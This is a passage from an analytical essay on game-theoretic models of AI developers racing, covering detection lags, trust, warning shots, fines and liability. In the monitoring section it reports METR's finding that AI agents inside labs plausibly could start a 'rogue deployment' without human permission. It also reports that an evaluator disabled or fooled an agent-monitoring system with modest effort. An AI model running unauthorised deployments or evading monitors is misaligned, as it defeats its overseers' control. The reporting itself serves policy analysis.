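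The firms must also agree about the hazard. Suppose that in the market-share example one firm believes the hazard started at 0.4 and the other believes it started at 0.1. When the worried firm stops at 1.7, the other doesn't follow, because by its own estimate it should carry on alone to about 3.6. The worried firm then loses market share and still faces the danger, so it has much less reason to stop at 1.7. As in Polborn's model, the firm that fears disaster least has the most influence on how much risk everyone takes.

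Perhaps the most doubtful assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is that the safety threshold is known, and research on climate agreements suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) found that treaties can easily keep countries below a catastrophic threshold if everyone knows where it is and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies typically makes coordination collapse. This is probably because a country at a known threshold would trigger the whole catastrophe by emitting slightly more, but would only slightly raise the risk if the threshold were uncertain.

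AI developers are closer to the uncertain case, because no measurement shows how capable a system can be before current safety methods fail. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* still stop when the danger point is unknown, but in the example they stop only after taking a 44 to 78 percent risk. Uncertainty could be worse for firms that are trying to pace, because they might believe they were on the threshold and then discover that safety was three years behind. With the numbers used earlier, they would then race instead of pausing.

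How the danger behaves after firms stop is just as important. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a permanent danger that stays at whatever level it has reached. A firm can then no longer escape the existing risk by stopping, and can only avoid adding to it. It stops when the gain from continuing is no more than

growth of the hazard / (discount rate + hazard).

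In the market-share example, this ratio never reaches 0.4, while firms that are level with each other gain at a rate of 0.8, so the argument no longer sets any limit on the race. Adding the same amount of hazard at every level of technology can even make the firms race for longer instead of stopping sooner, because they have less of a future to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. If existing AI can cause a catastrophe whether or not anyone builds more, a higher estimate of the danger doesn't necessarily give a profit-seeking firm a reason to stop.

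Any danger that a second active firm adds also doesn't change the limit. If the hazard were 0.4 with two active firms and 0.2 with one, the limit would still be 3.5, because it depends on when the last active firm would stop. In the single-choice games, by contrast, extra danger from the second racer made restraint easier.

Finally, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety progress costs the firms nothing and that they can't affect its speed. If they had to fund it, as firms do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each would benefit from its rival's safety research and might leave the funding to the rival. The threshold would then rise more slowly, which would raise both cutoffs and make pacing harder to sustain.

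## What rivals can see and whether they trust each other

The firms in the last section hold back partly because their rivals would respond at once if they sped up. If a rival finds out late, a firm that speeds up can get ahead before the rival responds. A deterrent that works when firms can see each other's speed may therefore fail when they can't, even though the danger is the same.

AI companies can hide their speed because they build and use models internally before releasing them. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a fixed delay passes before a model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. This delay is the detection lag, the time it takes a developer to learn that its rival has changed speed.

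### How a firm gains by speeding up in secret

Suppose safety advances at half top speed, as in the earlier example, and the lag is one year. Both firms have been pacing when one starts to race.

- During the first year, the racing firm's new products still come from its earlier, slower research, so the rival notices nothing and keeps pacing.
- At the end of that year, the firm has an internal lead worth six months of research at top speed. It releases the first of its faster-developed models, and the rival sees this and starts racing too.
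- During the second year, the rival's releases still come from the year in which it was pacing. The first firm's lead in products grows until it is also worth six months.
- From then on, both firms advance at top speed. The gap never closes, and both move further and further above the safety threshold.

The lead equals the lag multiplied by the firm's excess speed, or one year times one half in this example. At the example's profit rates, this lead makes the firm's profit 5 percent higher than in a race between equals and the rival's almost 10 percent lower. The rival can punish the firm by racing, but it can't erase the lead.

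Whether a firm gains by racing depends on the hazard and on how soon its rival responds. If the hazard above the threshold is 6 percent a year, pacing is worth 4.00 times a firm's initial annual profit. Racing is worth 3.85 times that profit if the rival responds immediately, 3.94 times if it responds after six months and 4.02 times if it responds after a year. Pacing can therefore last only if the rival would respond within about ten months. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to other hazards, assuming that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

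| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5 percent | 5 months |
| 6 percent | 10 months |
| 7 percent | 2 years |
| 8 percent | 3.5 years |
| 9 percent | 6 years |
| 10 percent or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

When the hazard is below 5 percent, the firms prefer racing together, so better monitoring can't help. Between 5 and 10 percent, only the fear of a quick enough response keeps them from racing. At 10 percent or more, a firm wouldn't gain from racing even if its rival never found out. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard level. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses profits without reducing the danger, because the more advanced firm determines the risk for both.

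These lags of several years assume that racing raises a firm's profits by only 20 percent a year. If profits, hazards and discount rates were all ten times higher, the permitted lags would be ten times shorter. The two years in the table would become about ten weeks, a limit that would be harder to stay within. The formula may also understate the lead because it assumes that a firm advances at a constant top speed. A company that uses its unreleased models for AI research might keep getting faster during the lag.

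### When a rival can't see that a firm has stopped

Slow detection also makes a race harder to end. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a race in which stopping is permanent and a rival learns that a firm has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and both remain in danger.

In their example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster per year if we measure time in years. A firm values stopping together at 10 times its current annual profit, racing together forever at 1.18 times, and stopping alone while its rival never notices and keeps racing at 0.74 times.

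Endless racing is an equilibrium if firms detect a stop at a rate below

discount rate × own gain / (hazard − own gain + loss from rival's progress) = 0.1 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15.

This is an average lag of 15 years. At that cutoff, the rival has only a one-in-16 chance of noticing the stop before disaster strikes. The firm accepts these odds because stopping together is worth much more than racing. Firms can accept slower detection when the technology is more dangerous, but they need faster detection when it is more profitable or when they are more impatient.

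Stopping together is also still an equilibrium when detection is slower. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, because the second firm gains some extra technology before it learns that the first has stopped. In the example, this advantage is worth 2.2 years of current profit if the average lag is a year and 0.5 years if it is a month. Firms therefore hold out for less time when detection is fast, and the frontier ends up closer to the limit that applies when they can see each other perfectly.

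### How much trust it takes

So far each firm has known that its rival would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Real developers might behave this way without being irrational, for instance if they think the danger is imaginary. Trust in this model is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being the type that would stop.

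If the average lag is two years, the example has three zones of trust.

| Probability that the rival would ever stop | What can happen between two firms that would |
|---|---|
| Below 9 percent | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9 to 17 percent | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17 percent | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and the chance that they race forever is limited |

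In the zone of high trust, the upper limit on the chance of an endless race is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that the rival would stop. At a probability of about 30 percent, those odds are twice what they are at the edge of the zone, so the chance of an endless race is at most a quarter. If the probability that the rival would stop is below 4.7 percent, the firms race forever even if they detect a stop instantly.

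The zones have different edges because firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. At this lag, stopping first takes more trust than stopping together, and faster detection makes it safer. But faster detection also gives each firm more reason to break an agreement on a common date, by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

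Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival would stop. If the rival does stop on the agreed date, a firm that waits for proof gets 4.1 when the average lag is four years, compared with 10 from stopping on time. Weighted by the 8.3 percent probability, the loss from waiting is 0.49. Waiting also keeps the firm from stopping alone beside a rival that never will, a benefit of 0.40 when weighted in the same way. The loss is larger than the benefit, so the firm keeps the agreement. If the average lag falls to two years, the weighted loss falls to 0.38, so the firm breaks the agreement.

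At this level of trust, stopping together works if the average monitoring lag is longer than about 2.3 years. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the lag is below about seven months. Between those values, every equilibrium is an endless race. Shortening the lag from three years to one would therefore make things worse, but shortening it further to six months would fix the problem.

This reversal happens only at unusual levels of trust, from 7 to 12 percent in the example, but the range depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the same formulas give a range of 57 to 70 percent, which is easier to imagine between real rivals. Two firms with 65 percent trust could then stop together at an average lag above 1.9 years, but not at one between 1.2 and 1.9 years. Developers that want to use monitoring to support a joint halt should probably have it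 working well before the halt begins.

### Knowing who is ahead

Monitoring can also reveal how capable a rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge usually raises the risk, because close competitors cut safety to beat each other. But the team with the best combination of capability and speed always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a state that is slightly behind can still win.

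They find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On average, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance is very likely to bring victory.

Solving their equations for two bitter rivals gives a much higher risk of disaster when the states know they are equally capable than when they know one is well ahead. Suppose that a performance lead of 0.1, on a scale where dropping every precaution gains 1, gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning. The risk of disaster is then 60 percent if the states are equal and 17 percent if one has an advantage of 1. Making the race twice as decisive raises the first risk to 80 percent but the second only to 18 percent.

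Overestimating a rival can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race for the atomic bomb, in which the US government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Openness may work less well for AI than for many other technologies. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when developers are improving an existing technology, because they then know how to turn resources into progress. Much of the competition between companies scaling up similar models fits this description. If several of these companies are also close together in the race, publishing their exact positions could make each more willing to cut safety.

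This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency, because the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once and can't use what they learn to respond to a rival that breaks an agreement. In principle, a monitor could confirm that each developer is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing who is ahead. Rivals would then know when to respond but would learn less about how close the race is.

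Tan expects the effect of verification to change over the course of a race. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader doesn't need to preempt it and can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right.

Near the end of the race, the same monitoring could make developers speed up. A developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own AGI in what Tan calls self-defence. If AGI is worth 50 in Tan's payoffs, with the earlier investment of 10 and loss of 100, a rival whose system has an 80 percent chance of being safe expects to gain by deploying it, while the follower expects to lose 20. The follower would then rather deploy first if its own system had more than a 60 percent chance of being safe, which means accepting up to twice the rival's risk of disaster.

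This argument is informal, because Tan's thresholds don't account for what either side knows, and it is strongest when the rival is sure to deploy. If AGI were worth only 20, neither developer would gain by deploying alone, and proof that both were ready but still waiting could reassure them. Monitoring would probably help most in that case if it showed intentions as well as abilities, but intentions are much harder to monitor. Tan suggests combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser, so that a developer about to come second has less reason to rush.

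### What developers can see of each other now

Released models are the easiest evidence to get, because rivals can test them as soon as they come out. But they show only what a company chose to release, not whether it has sped up since training them. Testing is also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

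Competing developers can let the same outside evaluator examine unreleased models that they hide from each other. METR, a research organisation that assesses the dangers of AI, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that this work gave it access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

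METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected more robust ones to become much more plausible within months. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, assumes that a model creates no risk until its release. If unreleased models are already dangerous, a firm that races in secret runs that risk before it earns anything from its lead. That makes cheating less attractive, but it also means the firm's rival faces a danger it can't see.

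Rivals can learn more from these findings about the dangers they share than about who is speeding up. The assessment covered February and March, so its information was already several weeks old when it appeared. Developers would need regular comparisons of each company's progress to detect a change of pace, and METR says it can repeat its assessment periodically.

The delay can be longer. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rivals could not read this judgement until almost four months after the date it described, although Anthropic's own report had come out in August. In the example above, a lag of four months still allows pacing if the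 hazard is at least about 5.4 percent a year. If the industry moved ten times as fast, the same delay would matter as much as one of more than three years.

An evaluator working inside a company could shorten or remove the lag, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend the arrangement. One METR researcher has already spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher was able to disable or fool that software with modest effort. An embedded evaluator with a different task could follow training runs and the use of unreleased models as they happened. But the evaluator would still miss projects the company hid, and rivals would learn only what the company let the evaluator report.

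Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, because details that prove how fast a company is moving may also show its rivals how to move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Rivals must then trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR reported that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

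A company that can veto the publication of an outside review could also use that power to hide that it is racing. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), they relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. If reviews were due on fixed dates, a missing one would at least warn rivals that something might be wrong.

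Monitoring computing power, which Tan lists among the tools of verification, would depend less on a company's cooperation with visitors. Meters on chips could show that a developer had started a much larger training run, possibly months before it released the result. They would be worse at showing what the chips were doing. A company could move computing power from serving customers to research without changing the total, and in Gan's model the share used for research determines a lab's speed. Meters would also miss undeclared chips and better methods that achieved the same progress with less computing power.

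Even with perfect monitoring of every developer's speed, rivals would still be unsure who would agree to stop. A developer can show its willingness most clearly by stopping first, but it will probably take that risk only if the others would notice quickly and it already has some reason to think they would follow.

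## What a shock changes

An accident, a near miss or a scientific finding might give a developer reason to think its rivals would follow if it slowed down. People who fear a race sometimes hope for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. Tan's hypothetical examples are a trading system that causes a financial crash while trying to maximise returns, a system that cuts off power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, and a terrorist group that uses a freely available model to make a new pathogen.

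### What an accident or a finding can change

A shock can change any of these:

- The size of the loss. An accident that kills thousands makes it easier to believe that a larger one could kill millions.
- The probability of disaster. A model that nearly escapes its developer's control shows that an escape is more likely than people had thought.
- Where the danger begins. Researchers might find that current safety methods fail above a certain level of capability.
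- What rivals know about each other's beliefs. If a disaster is on every news channel, each developer knows that the others have seen it too.
- What governments impose. After an accident, a legislature may fine unsafe developers or a regulator may stop them.

One event can change several of these factors, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, a near miss could raise the estimated probability of a disaster but also show that people can contain the damage.

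### Three shocks in the two-firm example

In the earlier example, two firms compete for a prize of 10. The probability of disaster is 0.10 if one races and 0.15 if both do, and each firm loses a further *L* if disaster occurs. Suppose both firms initially believe that *L* is 10.

| One firm's expected payoff | Both pace | It races alone | It paces alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
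| Before any shock (*L* = 10) | 5 | 7.1 | −0.1 | 2.75 | Racing is dominant |
| *L* rises to 40 | 5 | 4.1 | −3.1 | −1.75 | Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria |
| *L* rises to 70 | 5 | 1.1 | −6.1 | −6.25 | Pacing is dominant |
| *L* stays at 10, both probabilities triple | 5 | 3.3 | −2.3 | −1.75 | Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria |

Only the rise to 70 ends the race by itself. The rise to 40 and the tripled probabilities make mutual pacing stable, but if both firms are already racing, neither has a reason to stop alone.

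Raising the probability of catastrophe has more effect than raising the loss by the same proportion. Tripling the loss to 30 would leave racing dominant, because the cutoff is 31. Tripling the probabilities adds just as much to the expected loss, but it also makes the prize less likely to survive, so there is less to race for. A firm should then pace if it thinks its rival is more than 24 percent likely to pace, whereas the threshold is 60 percent when only the loss rises, to *L* = 40. Multiplying the probabilities by 3.5 would make pacing dominant.

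A shock changes what the firms choose only if they come to believe that racing itself has become more dangerous. If an accident convinces them only that existing systems may cause a disaster whatever anyone does next, both are worse off, but each one's better choice stays the same.

A shock can also raise the prize, because an accident that shows how dangerous a technology is may also show how powerful it is. If the prize doubles to 20, the cutoffs double to 62 and 134. A shock that raised the loss to 40 and doubled the prize would therefore leave racing dominant.

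A firm's choice also depends on whether it thinks its rival knows about the danger. Suppose both firms have read a confidential study showing that *L* is 40, but each thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the other has read it. A firm that hadn't read it would still believe that *L* is 10, and would race. So even if every reader were willing to pace, each firm would put the chance that its rival will pace at 50 percent at most. That is below the 60 percent it needs, so both race despite knowing the danger. A public event, whether a disaster or a warning like the one several chief executives gave in September 2026, removes the doubt about whether the rival knows.

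A government's response to a shock can matter more than the fear the shock causes. If racing carried a guaranteed penalty of 3, pacing would be each developer's better choice whatever the others did, even with *L* still at 10.

### Would a warning shot slow the race?

Tan thinks that a warning shot wouldn't slow the race by itself. It may convince developers that the loss, *D*, is larger than they thought, but *D* still cancels and the winner still takes everything. It could speed up the race if each developer believes it is safer than its rival, because the saviour premium grows with *D*. In Tan's view, a warning shot helps only if it is bad enough to make developers liable for unsafe deployment or lead to the prize being shared.

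Tan's formulas support the narrower claim that a warning shot can discourage preemption if it lowers people's estimate of π, the probability that an AGI is safe. A change in *D* alone doesn't move the preemption threshold. With the earlier investment of 10 and no prize for second place, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 20. If AGI is worth 15, a developer would deploy to beat its rival when π is 0.8, but when π is 0.5 it would do better to wait, whatever the rival did.

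The effect also depends on what developers blame for the accident. Suppose one of two equally safe developers has an accident, and the other now considers itself safer, so it gains a saviour premium and hurries. If the unlucky developer agrees that its rival is safer, the premium works in reverse and it holds back. With *D* at 200 and chances of safe deployment of 0.75 for itself and 0.80 for its rival, the unlucky developer's preemption threshold rises from 12.5 to about 27. If it blames bad luck instead, the accident only speeds up its rival.

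Tan cites another way fear could backfire, from the economists Growiec and Prettner. People who think extinction is likely care less about the future, so they invest less in preventing extinction.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, is more hopeful because it finds that a higher hazard favours pacing. In its example, a warning shot that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 4 to 7 percent a year would cross a cutoff at 5 percent, making pacing possible where before the firms could only race. A warning shot that raised the estimate to 11 percent would cross a second cutoff at 10 percent, above which racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. A shock can also make up for poor monitoring, because firms can sustain pacing despite longer detection lags when the hazard is higher.

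The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the rival behaves. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, because the race has already begun, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader's pause lowers the danger to both firms and its rival can slow down too. A warning shot is therefore probably more useful years before AGI than in the last days of a close race. But even an early one wouldn't slow the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model if it also revealed that safety research was too far behind to be worth waiting for.

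### Experiments with a shared disaster

Nobody has seen how developers respond to a large AI disaster, but economists have studied games in which a whole group loses money together. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at a German university and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, up to ten at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Each also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

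Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. The chips represented cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, although the researchers didn't tell the students this. Ten groups played each version of the game.

| Chips needed | Loss to each student | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
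| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the number of chips needed destroyed it, because each student's choice then had less effect on the outcome. If a group needs 150 chips and has 149, a student who buys one more for €1 avoids a loss of €15. If the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, the buyer gets €0.20 from a chip that costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

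A known threshold therefore makes the game a stag hunt, in which the disaster works like a penalty on anyone who holds back. Barrett's theory, which the experiment tested, predicted this. An uncertain threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The students behaved accordingly. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but between 75 and 82 percent bought fewer when they didn't know it.

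In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. They compared five versions of the game with 100 students each. An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, because the buyer gets €0.05 back. Their theory predicts cooperation only if one more chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by more than €0.95.

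| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of the lower risk from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

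Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results so closely that the two studies probably share those groups. If so, the two studies together are based on about 700 students, not 900.

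These students knew the range from the start, whereas a real finding would arrive during the race. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a test of this situation with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, the players lost 90 percent of the money they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

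| What the group knew about the threshold | Average paid into the fund | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90 percent |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30 percent |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40 percent |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70 percent |

Players learned from the warning only where the danger began, not that the disaster was worse or more likely. The precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the vaguer one didn't. Even the precise warning was unreliable. Contributions jumped in the round when it arrived and then declined, and only 20 percent of those groups reached the $132 needed to be completely safe. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance.

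### From students to AI companies

The arithmetic behind these results applies to AI better than the results themselves do. A player holds back when the loss from a catastrophe, multiplied by how much its own restraint lowers the probability of one, is greater than what it gives up by holding back. The same rule set the cutoffs in the two-firm example. The rule doesn't include group size, so having three players instead of ten wouldn't by itself restore cooperation when the threshold is uncertain.

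A larger loss could prevent the collapse seen among the students. For groups that needed between 100 and 200 chips, the rule requires a loss of at least €95 per student, about three times the €31 each had. The loss from an AI disaster could exceed the cost of a pause by a much wider margin than any experiment can reproduce, so the students' collapse doesn't prove that developers would fail too. But a firm that counts only its own profits is in a similar position to the students, because it can't lose more than it has.

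Smaller groups are less likely to include an unreliable player. When the threshold was known, only two of 200 students bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, but each caused a loss for their whole group. At that rate, about 10 percent of groups of ten would fail, but only about 3 percent of groups of three. Companies can also respond to each other over time, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students chose only once.

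Rivalry makes the problem harder for AI companies than for the students, who weren't competing for customers. A company that speeds up can take a rival's market. The students were also equally rich. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Tavoni and colleagues, with three rich and three poor players in each group. The software made the poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while the rich paid nothing, and the rich kept paying much less afterward. Non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. If AI companies are similar, an offer from the leader to slow down more than the others may help more than equal promises from everyone.

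The students also knew how likely each threshold was. AI developers don't have such odds, and in a similar game cooperation fell most when the players didn't have them.

### Nuclear fallout and the test ban

Nuclear testing provides an example of a public accident affecting a real rivalry. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The 15-megaton explosion was about two and a half times as large as the designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's crew died that September. In April 1954, the month after the test, Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, called for a halt to testing.

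The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, four years after Castle Bravo, while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963, nine years after Castle Bravo, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. By then they had also been through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so Castle Bravo alone doesn't explain the treaty.

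The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China didn't sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Castle Bravo accident mainly changed what people believed about fallout. Every atmospheric test added to the fallout, so a government that tested less exposed its own citizens to less of it. Scientists in many countries could measure the contamination, so the danger became common knowledge and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests. The shock helped to move testing underground, which removed most of the harm but let the competition in weapons continue. Castle Bravo also gave governments more reason to compete, because it showed that a hydrogen bomb could use solid fuel and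 be light enough for an aircraft to carry.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

A shock in December 2026 came from research rather than an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They also moved up the date of their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

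OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause in research, and accounts of whether the government asked for one conflict. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team working closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request for a pause and writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. The agency has since disputed such reports, according to the journalist Maura Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

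The size of the possible loss seems to have affected what the companies published. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two new attacks that affected no system in use. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, and the companies did not name any algorithm. But keeping a method secret is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing the development of its models, so the secrecy is weak evidence that a larger danger would make a company slow down.

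The companies' case against slowing research resembles Tan's assumption about the rival. They argue that the weaknesses have always existed and that adversaries could find them anyway, so slowing research wouldn't remove the danger. Yet withholding the methods makes sense only if it delays those adversaries. A delay is valuable because it gives users time to switch to safer cryptography. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the shock sped up safety work without slowing capabilities.

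The finding also made leading the race more valuable, since a state that could break its rivals' codes would have a large advantage over them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The same discovery therefore gives a government reason both to restrict research and to stay ahead in it.

Fallout was also much easier for outsiders to judge than encryption flaws are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on the same day, three federal bodies issued a notice finding no immediate and widespread threat and the NSA issued another describing a "significant threat". Without the details, rivals can't tell which notice is closer to the truth, so they have no common estimate of the loss. They would also struggle to verify a pause,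 because cryptographic research inside a company produces no fallout that outsiders could measure.

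## Penalties, liability and shared prizes

When fear of a shared loss isn't enough to slow a developer, rules can still do so by penalizing racing or by making second place worth more.

### Fining developers that race

In the two-firm example with *L* at 10, a firm gains an extra 2.1 by racing if its rival paces and an extra 2.85 if its rival races.

If a regulator detects every racer, a fine above 2.1 makes mutual pacing an equilibrium, and a fine above 2.85 also removes the racing equilibrium. Between those amounts the game is a stag hunt with both equilibria, so a fine can protect restraint between firms that already trust each other but can't end a race that has begun. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models drug companies, similarly finds that once an industry has almost abandoned its safety rules, restoring compliance by a given date takes a somewhat larger incentive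 than maintaining it would have, but there the reason is that compliance recovers slowly.

Fines and the fear of catastrophe together discourage racing. With *L* at 40, mutual pacing is an equilibrium even without a fine, and a fine of just over 1.35 removes the racing equilibrium.

No regulator catches everyone, and a firm that might escape will weigh the fine by its chance of being caught. To keep deterring firms, the fine therefore has to grow as detection gets worse.

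| Chance of catching a racer | Fine above which mutual pacing is an equilibrium | Fine above which mutual racing isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2.1 | 2.85 |
| 50 percent | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 25 percent | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| 10 percent | 21 | 28.5 |

Fining pacers by mistake raises the fine needed to deter racing, because a fine deters racing only to the extent that racers are more likely to pay it than pacers. If the regulator fines 50 percent of racers but also 20 percent of pacers, the fine needed to sustain mutual pacing rises from 4.2 to 7.

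The whole prize in the example is 10, so some of these fines are more than a firm could pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell's point that a "judgment-proof" party, one whose liability exceeds its assets, will disregard the excess. Suppose a regulator can take all of a firm's winnings but nothing else, and a disaster leaves no winnings to take. Even with the largest possible fine, the regulator must catch a racer at least 26 percent of the time to make mutual pacing stable, and at least 67 percent of the time to remove the racing equilibrium.

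### Making the deployer pay for a disaster

A regulator that can't observe racing could wait for a disaster and then hold the racers liable. In the example, a lone racer causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, so its liability must exceed 21 to outweigh the 2.1 it gains by racing. If two racers each owe the full amount, liability above 19 is enough to outweigh the gain of 2.85 from racing. Liability of just over 21 therefore makes pacing the better choice whatever the other developer does, while a shared loss would have to rise from 10 to 67 to do the same.

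But 21 is more than twice the prize, and the firm would owe it just after the disaster destroyed the prize. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, since an insurer can pay when the developer can't and has a reason to charge careless developers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether damages of about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover, would leave frontier AI companies judgment-proof. A global catastrophe would cost far more than that.

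Tan calculates how large a private penalty would have to be in the race to deploy AGI. The penalty *M* falls only on a developer whose AGI turns out to be unsafe. In a winner-takes-all race, it raises the preemption threshold to

(*I* + (1 − π)*M*) / π.

Tan's planner, who counts the disaster once for each developer, would deploy when the value of AGI reached

(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π.

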